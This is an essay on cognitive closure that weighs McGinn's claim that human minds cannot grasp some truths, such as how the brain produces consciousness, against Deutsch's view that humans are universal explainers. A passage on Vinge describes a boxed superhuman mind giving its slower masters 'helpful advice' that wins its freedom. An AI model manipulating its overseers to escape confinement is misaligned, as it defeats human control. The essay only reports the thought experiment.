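# Cognitive closure and universal explainers: whether some thoughts are beyond human minds

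## What it would mean for a thought to be beyond human reach

Cognitive closure is the idea that the way a mind is built can permanently prevent it from grasping certain true ideas. A dog will never learn calculus, and few people think better training would change that. Philosophers disagree about whether some truths are similarly beyond humans. The answer affects what we can hope to explain through science, and whether there could be minds that surpass ours roughly as ours surpass a dog's. The British philosopher Colin McGinn and the British physicist David Deutsch take opposite sides.

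McGinn holds that the human mind, which evolved like the human body, has limits in kind as well as degree. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), he calls a type of mind closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to understanding it. He thinks human minds are closed to at least one true theory, the one that explains how the brain gives rise to consciousness. He sees nothing miraculous in that theory and thinks a very different type of mind might find it easy.

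Deutsch, who laid the foundations of quantum computing, holds that humans can understand anything that can be understood. He calls a being with this ability a universal explainer. In his view, speed and memory are the only advantages an alien or artificial mind could have over a human one in what it could come to understand. He adds in *David Deutsch*, an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, that people could make up any shortfall in either with extra hardware.

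McGinn and Deutsch do not seem to have answered each other in print, so their disagreement must be reconstructed from separate writings. The claim that "humans could never think that" has several meanings, and the one McGinn defends may not be the one Deutsch rejects.

### Vinge's faster mind and better mind

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, needed an answer to this question for a forecast. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He used "singularity" to mean the point past which existing models of the future stop working.

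One proposal at the time was to keep a superhuman mind locked up and use its results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Ten years for the prisoner would be about five minutes for the masters. Within some years of the prisoner's time, he says, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge uses the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like this, which is human in kind but faster.

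Vinge says strong superhumanity would be more than faster thinking, though he admits that it is hard to say precisely what it would be. He compares it to speeding up a dog's mind enormously. He doesn't expect that a thousand years of "doggy living" would give the dog even one human insight, though he remarks that the result might be different if someone had first "cleverly rewired" its mind. He complains that most speculation about superintelligence deals with the weak kind, which is only faster, and he thinks the best guesses about the world after the singularity come from thinking about the strong kind.

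If a human with enough time could have every thought that the better mind has, then strong superhumanity adds no understanding beyond weak superhumanity. So Vinge needs the better mind to have thoughts that the faster one cannot, but he says little about what they might be. Late in the paper, he describes strongly superhuman beings that communicate far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. Nothing in this description shows that they would understand anything a person could not. For that, he relies on the analogy with the dog, which works only if humans are limited in the way the dog is, and Deutsch disputes that they are.

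### What "never" can mean

A person may be unable to discover an idea but still able to understand it when somebody explains it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the examples of people who can appreciate a great symphony they could never have composed, and of someone stuck on a Sudoku who can check a finished grid in a minute. McGinn gives an example of an idea that stays out of reach even with teaching. On his view, a man born blind will lack the concept of what it is like to see red, however much others tell him about it.

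Closure in McGinn's sense is an inability to grasp a concept, though much of his argument concerns how people arrive at new concepts. He imagines God handing us the property of the brain that explains consciousness, and thinks that we would then stop being mystified, but he treats this scenario as impossible. On his view, anyone who had the concept would see that it answered the question, but humans cannot come to have it. They can still be puzzled by the question. McGinn thinks that children can often appreciate a problem whose solution they could not yet formulate, and if he is right, being puzzled by something is no sign that the answer is within one's powers.

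Whether a thought is beyond human reach also depends on what help the thinker may have. Hardly anyone can multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, but most people who went to school can do it with a pencil and paper. Other cases seem to require a change in the person. A colour-blind shopper can use a phone to learn which tomatoes are red, but he would need different eyes or a different brain to see the difference as other shoppers do.

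Vinge describes several levels of augmentation, which he calls intelligence amplification. In 1993 he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. The next levels are teams linked by networks and then direct connections to the brain. He says that even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients, and that a link through the optic nerve might carry about a million. He suggests that adding a fast connection beyond the brain's existing pathways might require the hardware to be present while the embryo's brain is forming, and he proposes trying this in animals. It is unclear whether the result would be an old mind with an aid or a new type of mind.

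Both McGinn's claim and Deutsch's depend on where one stops on this ladder. In a footnote, McGinn says that a large increase in general intelligence would not help our descendants solve the mind-body problem, however big their frontal lobes, as long as they form their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. This covers a bigger brain of the same sort, but not one that forms its concepts in some other way. Deutsch sets no such stopping point in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview. He argues that if a person were born without the part of the brain that does mathematical insight, an artificial part that sent the same signals would supply that insight.

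He also guesses that intricate changes at the level of neurons could give an ape a fully human intellect. If such large changes count as help, quantum theory is not beyond apes either, and "humans can understand everything" is no longer a claim specifically about humans. Deutsch can reply that people already run the right program and need only more speed and memory, whereas an ape would have to be given the program. That claim is bolder and more interesting than the claim about surgery.

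Finally, a thing may be impossible in principle, or only impossible in the time available. No one will ever write out the square root of two as a decimal that ends, however long they live, though they can learn the short proof of why. By contrast, in an example of Deutsch's, a man named Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but never will, because he will never want it enough to learn it. Nothing about his brain prevents him. Deutsch accepts that there are limits of time. For example, there are travelling salesman problems, which ask for the shortest tour through a list of cities, that nobody could solve within the age of the universe. But he denies that any limit in principle lies behind these limits of time.

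A person can accept one of these "nevers" and reject the next. They might think that no human would ever come up with a certain theory unaided, but that any good student could learn it from a visitor who had it. They might agree with McGinn that consciousness will baffle every brain built like a human one, but still expect engineers to build another kind of brain that understands it. Or they might agree with Deutsch that nothing is closed to humans given unlimited time and memory, but expect almost everything to remain unthought because people will have neither.

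### The universal computer and the Church-Turing thesis

Deutsch's talk of speed and memory comes from the theory of computation, and judging his claim requires some of that theory. Before electronic machines, a computer was a person who did sums for a living. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that could do this work. It has a paper tape divided into squares and a scanner that reads one square at a time. The scanner can be in any of a finite number of internal states. Its state and the symbol it is reading together determine whether it next writes a symbol, erases one, moves along the tape, or changes state.

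Each of Turing's machines does one job, but he also designed a universal machine that can do the job of any of them. It reads a description of another machine, written on its tape as a list of instructions, and carries the instructions out. Almost every modern digital computer works this way. Computational universality is the ability of one machine, given enough time and memory, to run any program that any computer can run. A universal machine still cannot solve every problem. For example, no Turing machine can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop, and extra speed or memory does not change this.

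The Church-Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. "Effective" is a technical word here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) defines it, an effective method:

- consists of a finite number of exact instructions;
- produces the result in a finite number of steps, if the person following it makes no mistakes;
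- is something a human being could carry out with nothing but paper and pencil;
- demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that human being.

The Church-Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can compute anything a human clerk could work out by an effective method, such as long multiplication. Logicians generally accept the thesis, although nobody has proved that Turing's account of what a clerk does is correct and complete. Part of the evidence is that Church and Turing started from very different definitions and arrived at exactly the same set of functions.

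The Church-Turing thesis is about what a human clerk can compute by following rules. People often cite it as evidence that a computer can imitate any machine, physical process or brain, but it establishes none of these claims. In 1985, Deutsch proposed a separate, broader principle of physics, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. He argued that Turing's machine would fall short of this because it works in discrete steps and classical physics is continuous. He proposed a universal quantum computer that would do better, but did not prove that it could simulate every such system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is still an open question whether a Turing machine could simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy.

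Turing remarked that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, is in effect a universal machine. So the claim that a human being can run any program, given enough paper and time, is about as safe as any in this area. The further claim that every other possible mind is a program, and hence something a human could run, depends on the principle from physics, or at least a version of it that covers minds. But a human can run a program without understanding what it does. The man Turing describes gets the right answer by following rules, and an effective method, by definition, requires no insight from the person carrying it out.

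### What a computer can do at all, and what it can do at a bearable cost

Euclid's method of repeated division with remainder can determine whether two 400-digit numbers share a whole-number divisor greater than one in at most about 2,000 divisions. Finding the prime factors of just one of those numbers can be much harder. Trying every possible divisor up to the square root could take around 10^200 divisions. Cleverer methods exist, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes numbers of about this size that nobody could be expected to factor with current equipment and algorithms. Both problems are computable, which means that a machine with unlimited time would solve either.

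Complexity theory is the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, *n*. Roughly, theorists call a method efficient if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2^*n*. This distinction is crude, since a method that took *n*^10,000 steps would count as efficient but be useless. But Aaronson reports that it matches what works in practice often enough for theorists to be comfortable with it, and he argues that the gaps between efficient and inefficient methods are so large that one has to treat them as qualitative. He compares them to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

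If Vinge's faster mind ran a million times faster than a human one, it could handle a case a thousand times larger than a human could in the same period, on a task whose number of steps grows as *n*². Speed helps very little on a task that requires searching through every string of *n* binary symbols. There, the faster mind could handle strings only about twenty symbols longer, since 2^20 is roughly a million.

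Mathematical proof may be a problem of that sort. In a 1956 letter, the logician Kurt Gödel considered the task of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer could try every string, but for *n* = 1,000 that means 2^1,000 candidates, and Aaronson notes that the universe would decay into black holes and radiation first. Checking a given proof is quick. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently. It remains unsolved, and almost all complexity theorists work on the assumption that the answer is no. The difference between finding and checking a proof is similar to the difference between discovering and grasping an idea, but not quite the same, since a reader can verify every line of a proof and still miss the idea behind it.

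A mind with a much better method for some family of problems could therefore beat a mind that was only faster, by a margin that no realistic increase in speed would close. This might well look like strong superhumanity, but whether it was would depend on whether the other mind could learn the method once somebody explained it, as schoolchildren learn Euclid's.

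## McGinn's argument that human minds are closed to some truths

McGinn defines closure by how a mind forms its concepts, and his definition covers properties as well as theories. It applies to types of mind, so a person who cannot follow a proof that other people follow is not closed to it in this sense. Some things are also unknowable for reasons unrelated to minds. As Vlerick and Boudry (2017) point out in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, nobody can observe what lies past the edge of the visible universe, and an alien in our position couldn't either, however good its brain.

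McGinn thinks cognitive closure is ordinary in nature. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and every species perceives only part of what is there. The invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum are as real as the visible part. So he sees no reason to conclude that something does not exist just because some minds, or all human minds, cannot conceive of it. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Thomas Nagel had already argued that parts of reality may lie outside human thought. McGinn identifies a specific case, the mind–body problem, and gives reasons why people cannot solve it. De Léon (1995), in *The Limits of Thought and the Mind–Body Problem*, credits him with this but disagrees with him on almost every detail.

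### The Humean mind

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume held that all our ideas are copies of "impressions", roughly sensations and feelings. McGinn thinks Hume was wrong about people, but he thinks a mind like this could exist and that dogs and monkeys may have one. A Humean mind can think only of what it could perceive. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never understand a theory that relies on atoms.

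A Humean mind might still notice that something needs explaining. It could observe, for example, that the pressure of a gas kept at constant volume rises with its temperature, and wonder whether the two must rise together or merely happen to. To find out, it would need the theory of molecules, which it cannot have. McGinn expects that a reasonably intelligent and curious Humean mind would find the physical world permanently mysterious, and might well attribute the mystery to the world instead of to itself. He suspects that people do the same with consciousness. The human mind may not follow Hume's principles, he says, but it must follow some principles, and someone would have to argue that these happen to let people solve every problem they can notice.

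The English philosopher John Locke thought that perception tightly limits our ideas of matter, and he concluded that the true science of matter would always be beyond us. McGinn admits that Locke now looks wrong. Physicists went on to form concepts that Locke's theory did not allow for. Like Locke, McGinn argues from a theory of how people form concepts to a limit on what they can explain, so his conclusion is no more secure than that theory.

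### Understanding a question but not its answer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objects to the comparison with animals. In *The Brain and its Boundaries* (Dennett, 1991), a review of the book in which McGinn reprinted his paper, he remarks that a monkey can understand neither questions about electrons nor their answers. It "isn't baffled, not even a little bit". People, however, do understand the open questions about consciousness. Dennett says McGinn needs a real example of a creature that definitely understands some question but definitely could never understand the answer.

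In 2003 the philosopher Uriah Kriegel turned this complaint into an argument from the logic of questions. *Objections to McGinn's Cognitive Closure Argument*, an undergraduate thesis (Bevandić, 2017), sets it out in detail. A person can understand the question "What is John's weight?" without knowing what John weighs, but must know that "150 pounds" would be an answer and "yes" would not. On the usual account in logic, a question is defined by its set of possible answers. Kriegel applies this to problems and their solutions. Someone who cannot conceive of any solution to a problem cannot tell that problem apart from others, and so does not fully understand it. If humans could not understand any possible solution to the mind-body problem, they would not understand the problem, yet McGinn writes as if they do.

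Kriegel allows that people may fail to make the discovery that would solve the problem of consciousness. But he objects to the claim that the structure of human concepts would prevent people from understanding the solution.

Erhan Demircioğlu, a philosopher at Koç University in Istanbul, defends McGinn against Dennett and Kriegel, who say that animals are closed to electrons or trigonometry because they cannot understand the questions. In *On an argument from analogy for the possibility of human cognitive closure*, Demircioğlu (2016) distinguishes this from closure that has nothing to do with language. A colour-blind animal's inability to see red, for example, does not come from failing to understand questions about red. If animals can be closed to things in this second way, the comparison between animals and people still has some force.

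Demircioğlu addresses the logic of questions in *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism*, a 2017 reply to Kriegel. According to Bevandić, he points out that a child can ask where something is, even though some possible answers would involve the theory of relativity. Similarly, a person who can count only to ten, and who knows kilograms but not pounds, still understands the question about John's weight. Demircioğlu also thinks McGinn does have some conception of a solution, because McGinn says it would make the link between brain and consciousness as unremarkable as that between the liver and bile.

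Demircioğlu's logic seems right. People often know what an answer must explain before they have the concepts to state it. The Humean mind can look for "whatever makes the pressure follow the temperature" without the concept of a molecule. But his examples do not quite supply what Dennett asked for. The child will grow up and may study physics, and the person who counts to ten can learn to count further. A colour-blind person who asks what it is like to see red is a closer example, but lacks an experience more than an explanatory theory. The Humean mind would be a perfect example if it existed. McGinn's view that one can understand a why-question and be closed to its answer is therefore coherent, but nobody in this exchange has given a real example.

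Demircioğlu also points to another reply open to McGinn, who could concede that people do not properly understand the mind-body problem and say that this is a symptom of closure too. In his first footnote, McGinn says that the problem is oddly hard to state, and he blames our inadequate conceptions of the brain and consciousness. Kriegel responds that people who do not understand a problem should not make bold claims about whether they can solve it. This seems fair, because much of McGinn's evidence is that people who think about the problem cannot imagine what would solve it.

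### Why there should be anything to find

A mind can only be closed to an explanation that exists, so McGinn begins his main argument by claiming that consciousness has one. He holds that some natural property of the brain, P, is responsible for consciousness, and that some theory, T, describes P and fully explains how conscious states depend on brain states. Organisms evolved from lifeless matter, and nobody now thinks this took a miracle. Consciousness is a later biological development, so he expects it to have a natural explanation too.

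McGinn finds it implausible that the links between brain states and experiences are brute facts, with no further explanation. He thinks brain states cause conscious states through some kind of necessary connection, which would make sense to anyone who understood it. He argues for this rather briefly. If the links were brute, there would be no hidden theory for people to miss.

McGinn argues that we could look for P in only two places, consciousness itself and the brain, and that neither search could succeed. He calls the long record of failure suggestive but hardly conclusive, and does not base his argument on it.

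### Looking inward, and the problem of the bat

People know their own experiences by introspection, which is awareness of what is going on in their own minds. A person with toothache knows what it feels like, but introspection does not show them that the feeling depends on neurons. McGinn thinks that no amount of careful attention would change this. Analysing the concept of pain would not help either, just as biologists could not have found out how life arises from matter by reflecting on the word "life". This part of the argument is fairly secure, since few people would expect introspection alone to solve the problem.

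He adds a more ambitious argument about the experiences of bats, which find their way by listening to echoes. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose that people had a general theory of how each kind of brain produces its own kind of experience.
2. They would then understand how a bat's brain produces the bat's experience of echoes.
3. That experience is one of the things the theory is about, so they could understand the theory only if they had a concept of the experience.
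4. But people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience that they have themselves.
5. So people cannot have the general theory.

De Léon objects that McGinn switches between two uses of P. P could be the property that makes a brain conscious at all, or the one that makes its experience an experience of echoes. To understand a theory of the first property, people would only need to know what it is like to be conscious, which they do. De Léon admits that the two properties may not be so easy to separate. He also questions why grasping P would give someone the theory that explains consciousness. On one philosophical account, to grasp a property is to know what it can cause in combination with other properties. Just as a doctor can know what a drug does to patients without knowing how it works, a scientist might know all about P without realising that it is responsible for consciousness.

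The fourth step has critics too. Dennett complains that McGinn assumes, without argument, that people cannot conceive of the bat's experience and that a man born blind cannot grasp the experience of red. The third step is also less obvious than it looks. In *Cognitive Closure De Dicto and De Re* (2021), McGinn still describes bat experience as a gap in his conceptual scheme, but notes that he can refer to it, since bats and their experiences exist in his surroundings. So people could at least state a theory that mentioned bat experience. McGinn would presumably say they would not understand it, because one of its terms would be only a label to them.

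Even if every step of the bat argument is right, its conclusion is narrower than McGinn's thesis. He says himself that people who had solved the problem for their own case still could not solve it for bats and Martians. The bat argument therefore gives no reason to think that people cannot explain human consciousness, and McGinn needs his argument about the brain to support that claim.

### Looking at the brain

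A surgeon who looks into a patient's brain can see its shape, colour and texture, but not what the patient is feeling. McGinn takes this to be obvious, and argues that P, the property that explains how the brain produces consciousness, would be invisible too. He asks the reader to think of any perceptible property of the brain that would remove the mystery. He is confident that no one can, just as no one can think of a visible property of a rock that would make it clear that the rock was conscious.

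His explanation is that the senses present things in space, with shapes, positions and movements, while consciousness does not seem to consist of smaller processes laid out in space. He contrasts consciousness with the liquidity of water. A liquid and its molecules are both spatial, so people can see how the molecules' behaviour produces the liquid's.

De Léon cannot think of a suitable property either, but says that this does not make finding one impossible in principle. Perhaps we already know of a property that would do, and lack only the theory that would show us how. Bevandić makes a similar point with an example from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who discusses about a dozen arguments that light could not be reduced to anything physical. Electromagnetic theory refutes them all, but someone who knew nothing of that theory could have stared at magnets and charged objects for years without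 seeing what they had to do with light. Bevandić suggests that work on some other problem might one day give people the concepts they need for this one.

It is also hard to say what P could be. If no spatial property can explain consciousness, then P is presumably non-spatial, but it is still a property of the brain, which is spatial. Işıkgil (2016), in *A Study on McGinn's Mysterianism*, argues that this creates new puzzles of the same kind, since we can now ask how the non-spatial property relates to the spatial brain. A property that connects two things ought to have something in common with both. McGinn can reply that people would find P's place in the brain puzzling if they are closed to P. But he could defend any property this way, however strange, so the reply gives no positive support to P.

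Demircioğlu defended McGinn against Kriegel, but in *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* he argues that McGinn's reasons for believing in closure contradict McGinn's claim that a natural explanation exists. Işıkgil (2017), in *An Analysis on McGinn's Mysterianism*, replies that there is no contradiction.

### Inferring what no one can perceive

McGinn accepts that being unable to perceive P is not enough to put it out of reach, because scientists often infer things they cannot perceive. But he argues that inference would not lead to P either. He relies on what he calls a principle of homogeneity, according to which the concepts people introduce to explain their observations are of the same general kind as what they observed. For example, people get the concept of a molecule by thinking of objects they can see and imagining much smaller ones. If the visible properties of the brain cannot explain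 consciousness, then smaller or more hidden versions of them cannot explain it either.

McGinn says the same result follows even if people can form theoretical concepts more freely than this. Scientists introduce an unobservable property when they need it to explain their data. The data from looking at a brain are physical, and physical causes are enough to explain them. A scientist explaining these data therefore never needs to mention consciousness, or P, the property that explains it. He concludes that brain research alone could go on forever without giving anyone a reason to introduce P.

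De Léon replies that this account of concepts is very close to the one McGinn rejected when he said that human minds are not Humean. People may have other sources of concepts, including introspection. McGinn also accepts that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from either perception or introspection.

McGinn also considers the evidence from perception and from introspection separately. But a researcher can record a patient's brain activity and ask her what she is feeling, so that the data to explain include her experience. McGinn allows that people can understand a connection between two things even if they know about one through perception and the other through introspection. He therefore has to explain why they could not form a new concept from both sources together. He says that a concept drawn from one source will never work for the other, but this does not rule out a concept that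 belongs to neither.

McGinn did consider such a concept. In a passage Dennett quotes from the book, McGinn describes a "mediating level" that would be neither phenomenological nor physical and would explain how the two connect. He thinks describing it would take radical conceptual innovation, which is "probably beyond us". Dennett replies that cognitive scientists already use concepts of this kind when they describe what the brain does as software. He accuses McGinn of working out what a scientific explanation of consciousness would need without checking whether scientists have it.

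Dennett finds this neglect embarrassing in someone who claims to know the limits of human thought. He accepts that there may be things humans will never understand. But he says that our unaided brains could probably not manage even long division, and that people have got much further by handing some of the work to pencil and paper, and then to computers. He thinks a philosopher should at least look at the concepts these tools have made available before declaring a limit. He also counts seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages of McGinn's argument, and says that each introduces a claim that a cognitive scientist would dispute.

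McGinn can answer the proposal about software. At the start of the 1989 paper, he rejected functionalism, the view that a state is mental because of the causal role it plays, and said he was writing for people who were still perplexed. A complete description of the brain's software might tell us how a person recognises a face or reports a pain, but he would still ask why any of this feels like something. Dennett does not settle that question in his review.

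But the example of software seems to damage the principle of homogeneity. A program has no shape or size, and the same one can run on a silicon chip or be worked through by a person with paper. Turing and others developed the concept of software largely through mathematics, and scientists later applied it to brains. So people have introduced a concept to explain the brain, and it is not a smaller version of something they saw there. Software may be the wrong concept for explaining consciousness. McGinn could then say that every concept people have tried so far has failed, but this is a weaker claim than saying that human ways of forming concepts can only produce failures.

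### Having a theory without feeling that one understands it

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses two things that people mean by "understanding". One is to have an accurate theory of some part of the world. The other is to have an intuitive sense of how the theory could be true. If people are unable in principle to produce the true theory of something, they are representationally closed to it. If they are unable in principle to get an intuitive grasp of the theory, even when somebody has stated it correctly, they are psychologically closed. This gives four possible predicaments:

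| | People can produce the true theory | People cannot produce the true theory |
|---|---|---|
| **They have an intuitive grasp** | The true theory is available and makes sense to them. | They grasp a false theory and may think they have the answer. |
| **They lack an intuitive grasp** | They have a true theory that never makes sense to them. | The true theory is out of reach, and would make no sense to them if they were given it. |

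McGinn says that people cannot produce the true theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry reply that his arguments show, at most, that the theory would never make sense to people. They claim that he overlooks the possibility that people could have a true theory without grasping it intuitively.

Vlerick and Boudry use quantum mechanics as their example. As they describe the theory, a particle can be in two locations at once, and perhaps no one will ever find this intuitive. Physicists can still use the Schrödinger equation to accurately describe how such particles behave. If the theory is broadly correct, then people have access to this part of the world even if they find it counterintuitive. Vlerick and Boudry add that intuitions can change. The ideas that the earth moves and that solid objects are mostly empty space once seemed just as absurd.

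This criticism applies more to some parts of the 1989 paper than to others. The claim that P is not perceptible does rest on a feeling, because McGinn's reason for it is that nothing we could perceive in the brain would stop us being baffled. In his argument about inference, McGinn instead claims that people could never acquire the concept of P, which would make them representationally closed. But he relies on the same feeling when he says that concepts modelled on visible properties are hopeless, so the criticism partly applies here too.

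Near the end of the 1989 argument, McGinn does consider whether people might already have the true theory and still find it mysterious, because they know about the brain through perception and about consciousness through introspection. He says that this view deserves to be taken seriously, but rejects it, partly on the grounds that nobody is baffled by a connection between something they touch and something they see. His reply addresses only one reason why a true theory might go on feeling wrong. It doesn't address another that Vlerick and Boudry suggest, which is that human intuitions evolved to help our ancestors survive and reproduce, and are unreliable guides to the deeper structure of the world.

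The disagreement is then about what the true theory would have to do. Suppose that scientists had equations that correctly predicted, from a description of any brain, whether it was conscious and what it was experiencing. Vlerick and Boudry could say that people would then have an accurate theory of consciousness, provided that it formed a coherent whole, whether or not it felt satisfying. McGinn could say that the equations only listed correlations, and that the theory he means would make the connection between brain and experience intelligible. His position is consistent, but it makes closure a less dramatic claim than it first appears, because people could be closed to the theory of consciousness and still be able to predict whether any brain is conscious and what it feels.

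Vlerick and Boudry also suggest that the mind-body problem might be badly posed. For example, no one should expect a natural explanation of how an eternal soul enters and leaves the body, because there may be no such thing to explain. They say only that McGinn's argument does not show that human minds are closed to anything, including the things on his list, and they do not claim to have proved the opposite.

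### Understanding things as combinations of parts

In *Problems in Philosophy* (1993), McGinn proposed a more general account of what human minds can understand. He called it CALM, for "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings". As Vlerick and Boudry describe the conjecture, people understand a thing by identifying its simple elements and the laws by which those elements interact. For example, people explain water's liquidity by the behaviour of its molecules. McGinn claims that conscious states do not result from the parts of the brain in this way, so people cannot understand how the brain produces them.

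CALM gives McGinn a better answer to Dennett than the principle of homogeneity did. A program is not spatial, but it is a lawful combination of simple steps, so it is the kind of thing humans understand. McGinn can therefore accept that software is a new sort of concept and still say that it is the wrong sort for consciousness. But he now has to defend two large claims: that people can understand only lawful combinations of parts, and that consciousness is not one. The evidence for the second is again that nobody can see how consciousness could be such a combination. And if physicists have successful theories that do not fit the pattern, as some might say of quantum mechanics, then the pattern limits at most what people find intuitive, which was Vlerick and Boudry's point.

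The 1993 book also extends closure to the nature of the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. The inclusion of free will is surprising because McGinn had said in a 1989 footnote that no unknowable property reconciles free will with determinism. He had added that the concept contains "internal incoherencies", so it would be much more reasonable to deny that free will exists than to deny that consciousness does. Four years later he treated free will as real but beyond people's ability to explain. He had taken the same bafflement first as a sign of a confused concept and then as a sign of a hidden truth, which suggests that people cannot tell from bafflement alone which of the two they are facing.

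McGinn's later statements are broader still. In *Mysterianism Revisited* (2014), he lists among his main tenets that mechanism sets the basic standard for what humans find intelligible, and that perhaps nothing in nature is fully intelligible to us. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized* (undated), he calls closure "a biological law" and says that the explanations people have suggested for it are "not very impressive". If nothing in nature is fully intelligible, then humans have built physics and chemistry without full intelligibility, and the lack of it need not stop them from building a science of consciousness.

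### Closed to humans, or closed to every mind

McGinn calls a problem relatively closed if some kinds of mind could solve it and others could not, and absolutely closed if no possible mind could. He thinks most closed problems are only relatively closed. Armadillos cannot do elementary arithmetic, for example, but people can. He does not say which kind the mind-body problem is, but he would not be surprised if it were absolutely closed.

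McGinn thinks that if every mind has to form its concepts from perception and introspection, however loosely, then no mind, not even a superhuman one, could understand how it is related to its own body. But he can just about make sense of a mind that thinks about brains and experiences the way people think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection. Such a mind might understand the relation easily. He suggests that God's mind might be like this, and admits that it would be very different from any mind we can readily imagine.

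This is why he doesn't expect larger frontal lobes to help. A cleverer mind with the same sources of concepts would still be looking in the same two places. McGinn suspects that the missing theory is simple. Consciousness appeared early in evolution and is found throughout the animal kingdom, while language came later and seems more complex, yet people have made more progress in explaining language. He thinks we miss P because human thinking leads away from it, not because it is too complicated. If he is right, to understand consciousness a mind would need a different source of concepts rather than more speed or a better memory, and it might be no better than a person at anything else.

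## The wider case: animals, children and concepts we lack

Even if McGinn is wrong about consciousness, human minds may be closed to something else. Several philosophers and scientists have argued from facts about evolution, animals and children that some truths are out of reach, without saying which. This claim is more modest than McGinn's, and it avoids Dennett's objection that monkeys are not baffled by electrons, because it does not require anyone to feel baffled. If some ideas are beyond people, people may think about them as little as monkeys think about electrons.

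### Limits as a fact of biology

Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems and mysteries. As Vlerick and Boudry explain his terms, human minds could in principle solve a problem, but not a mystery. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* (2014), Chomsky adds that a mystery is always a mystery for a particular kind of organism. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can only sometimes match, and then only with sophisticated instruments.

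Chomsky's usual example is a rat in a maze. He puts it most plainly in *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, a conversation between the two linguists. People can train a rat to run quite complicated mazes, he says, but never one that requires turning right at every prime number. The rat lacks the concept of a prime number, and nobody can give it one. He asks why something similar shouldn't be true of us.

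Chomsky cites no experiment, and a real one would need some care. A rat might learn by rote which way to turn at the first ten junctions, so the test would be whether it chose correctly at junctions it had never reached in training. Still, few people would bet on the rat. The argument he builds around it runs roughly as follows:

1. Humans are organisms, and every organism has a genetic endowment that lets it develop in certain ways.
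2. An endowment that allows some kinds of development rules out others. For example, what lets people grow arms and legs prevents them from growing wings.
3. Minds depend on this endowment just as bodies do.
4. So there are things that human minds cannot do, and a mind built differently might find some of them simple.

Chomsky thinks this is so obvious that "truism" would be a better name for it than "new mysterianism", the philosopher Owen Flanagan's label for views like McGinn's. His premises are hard to dispute, but they show only that human minds have limits of some kind, not where those limits are or that any true theory lies beyond them. People have no wings, yet they fly in aircraft. And a universal computer has one definite design, yet it can run any program that another computer can run. So a mind could have a definite structure and still be able to grasp every explanation that any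 other mind could.

Chomsky also replies briefly to Deutsch, who had written that human progress is potentially unbounded. He says that something infinite can still have limits. English is infinite but doesn't include Greek, and the whole numbers are infinite but don't include all the real numbers. This is a fair objection to arguing from endless progress alone, since people could improve their explanations forever and still not explain some subjects. But the examples help Chomsky less than they seem to, because English speakers can learn Greek, and mathematicians who started with whole numbers went on to develop the real numbers.

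Chomsky takes a possible example of a human mystery from the history of science. Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries thought the world was a machine whose parts moved by pushing on one another, and that people understood something only if a craftsman could in principle build a device that worked the same way. But in Newton's physics, gravity acts across empty space without anything pushing, which Newton himself called an absurdity. According to Chomsky, scientists then quietly lowered their goal from understanding the world to understanding theories about it, and later generations grew so used to gravity that they forgot it had seemed inconceivable.

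If this is a case of closure, it is only psychological closure, since people have used the theory successfully for centuries. So the best historical example of a mystery gives little support to the claim that there are true theories people cannot find.

Another of Chomsky's examples gives a reason to be cautious about calling a problem a mystery. In 1927 the philosopher Bertrand Russell observed that scientists could not then reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. Chomsky says nobody could ever have reduced them to physics as it stood at the time. Quantum theory changed physics, and the new physics fitted a chemistry that had hardly changed. Before that, the gap between the two sciences might have looked just like one no human could close.

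### The concepts a mind can acquire

McGinn's "closure" is close to what Jerry Fodor called "epistemic boundedness". In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that to believe a theory, a person must first be able to think of it as a hypothesis, which requires the right concepts. The mind's structure limits which concepts a person can acquire. Unless those concepts include every one that a true theory requires, people cannot even consider some truths. Fodor thought that any plausible account of how people acquire concepts would include some built-in limit of this kind.

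But a small stock of basic concepts can have a very large range. Engineers can build a circuit for every possible rule of true-or-false logic from copies of a single component, the NAND gate, which outputs "false" only when both its inputs are "true". Fodor's argument doesn't settle whether the human stock of concepts is likewise enough to explain the world.

Evolution gives some reason to expect gaps in what humans can think. As the philosopher Thomas Hofweber sets out the case in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?* (2016), human minds developed to deal with fairly stable, medium-sized objects, some of which our ancestors needed to eat or avoid. Much of reality is not like that, so it would be surprising if such minds could represent everything there is. The psychologist Steven Pinker has a similar worry, according to The Conversation's *Human intelligence*, and asks why natural selection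 would have given our ancestors the brainpower to understand the wider cosmos if they could spread their genes without it. Intelligence also takes resources, as the physicist David Wolpert points out in an essay on what people cannot even conceive (2022), so having more of it than one needs is a disadvantage.

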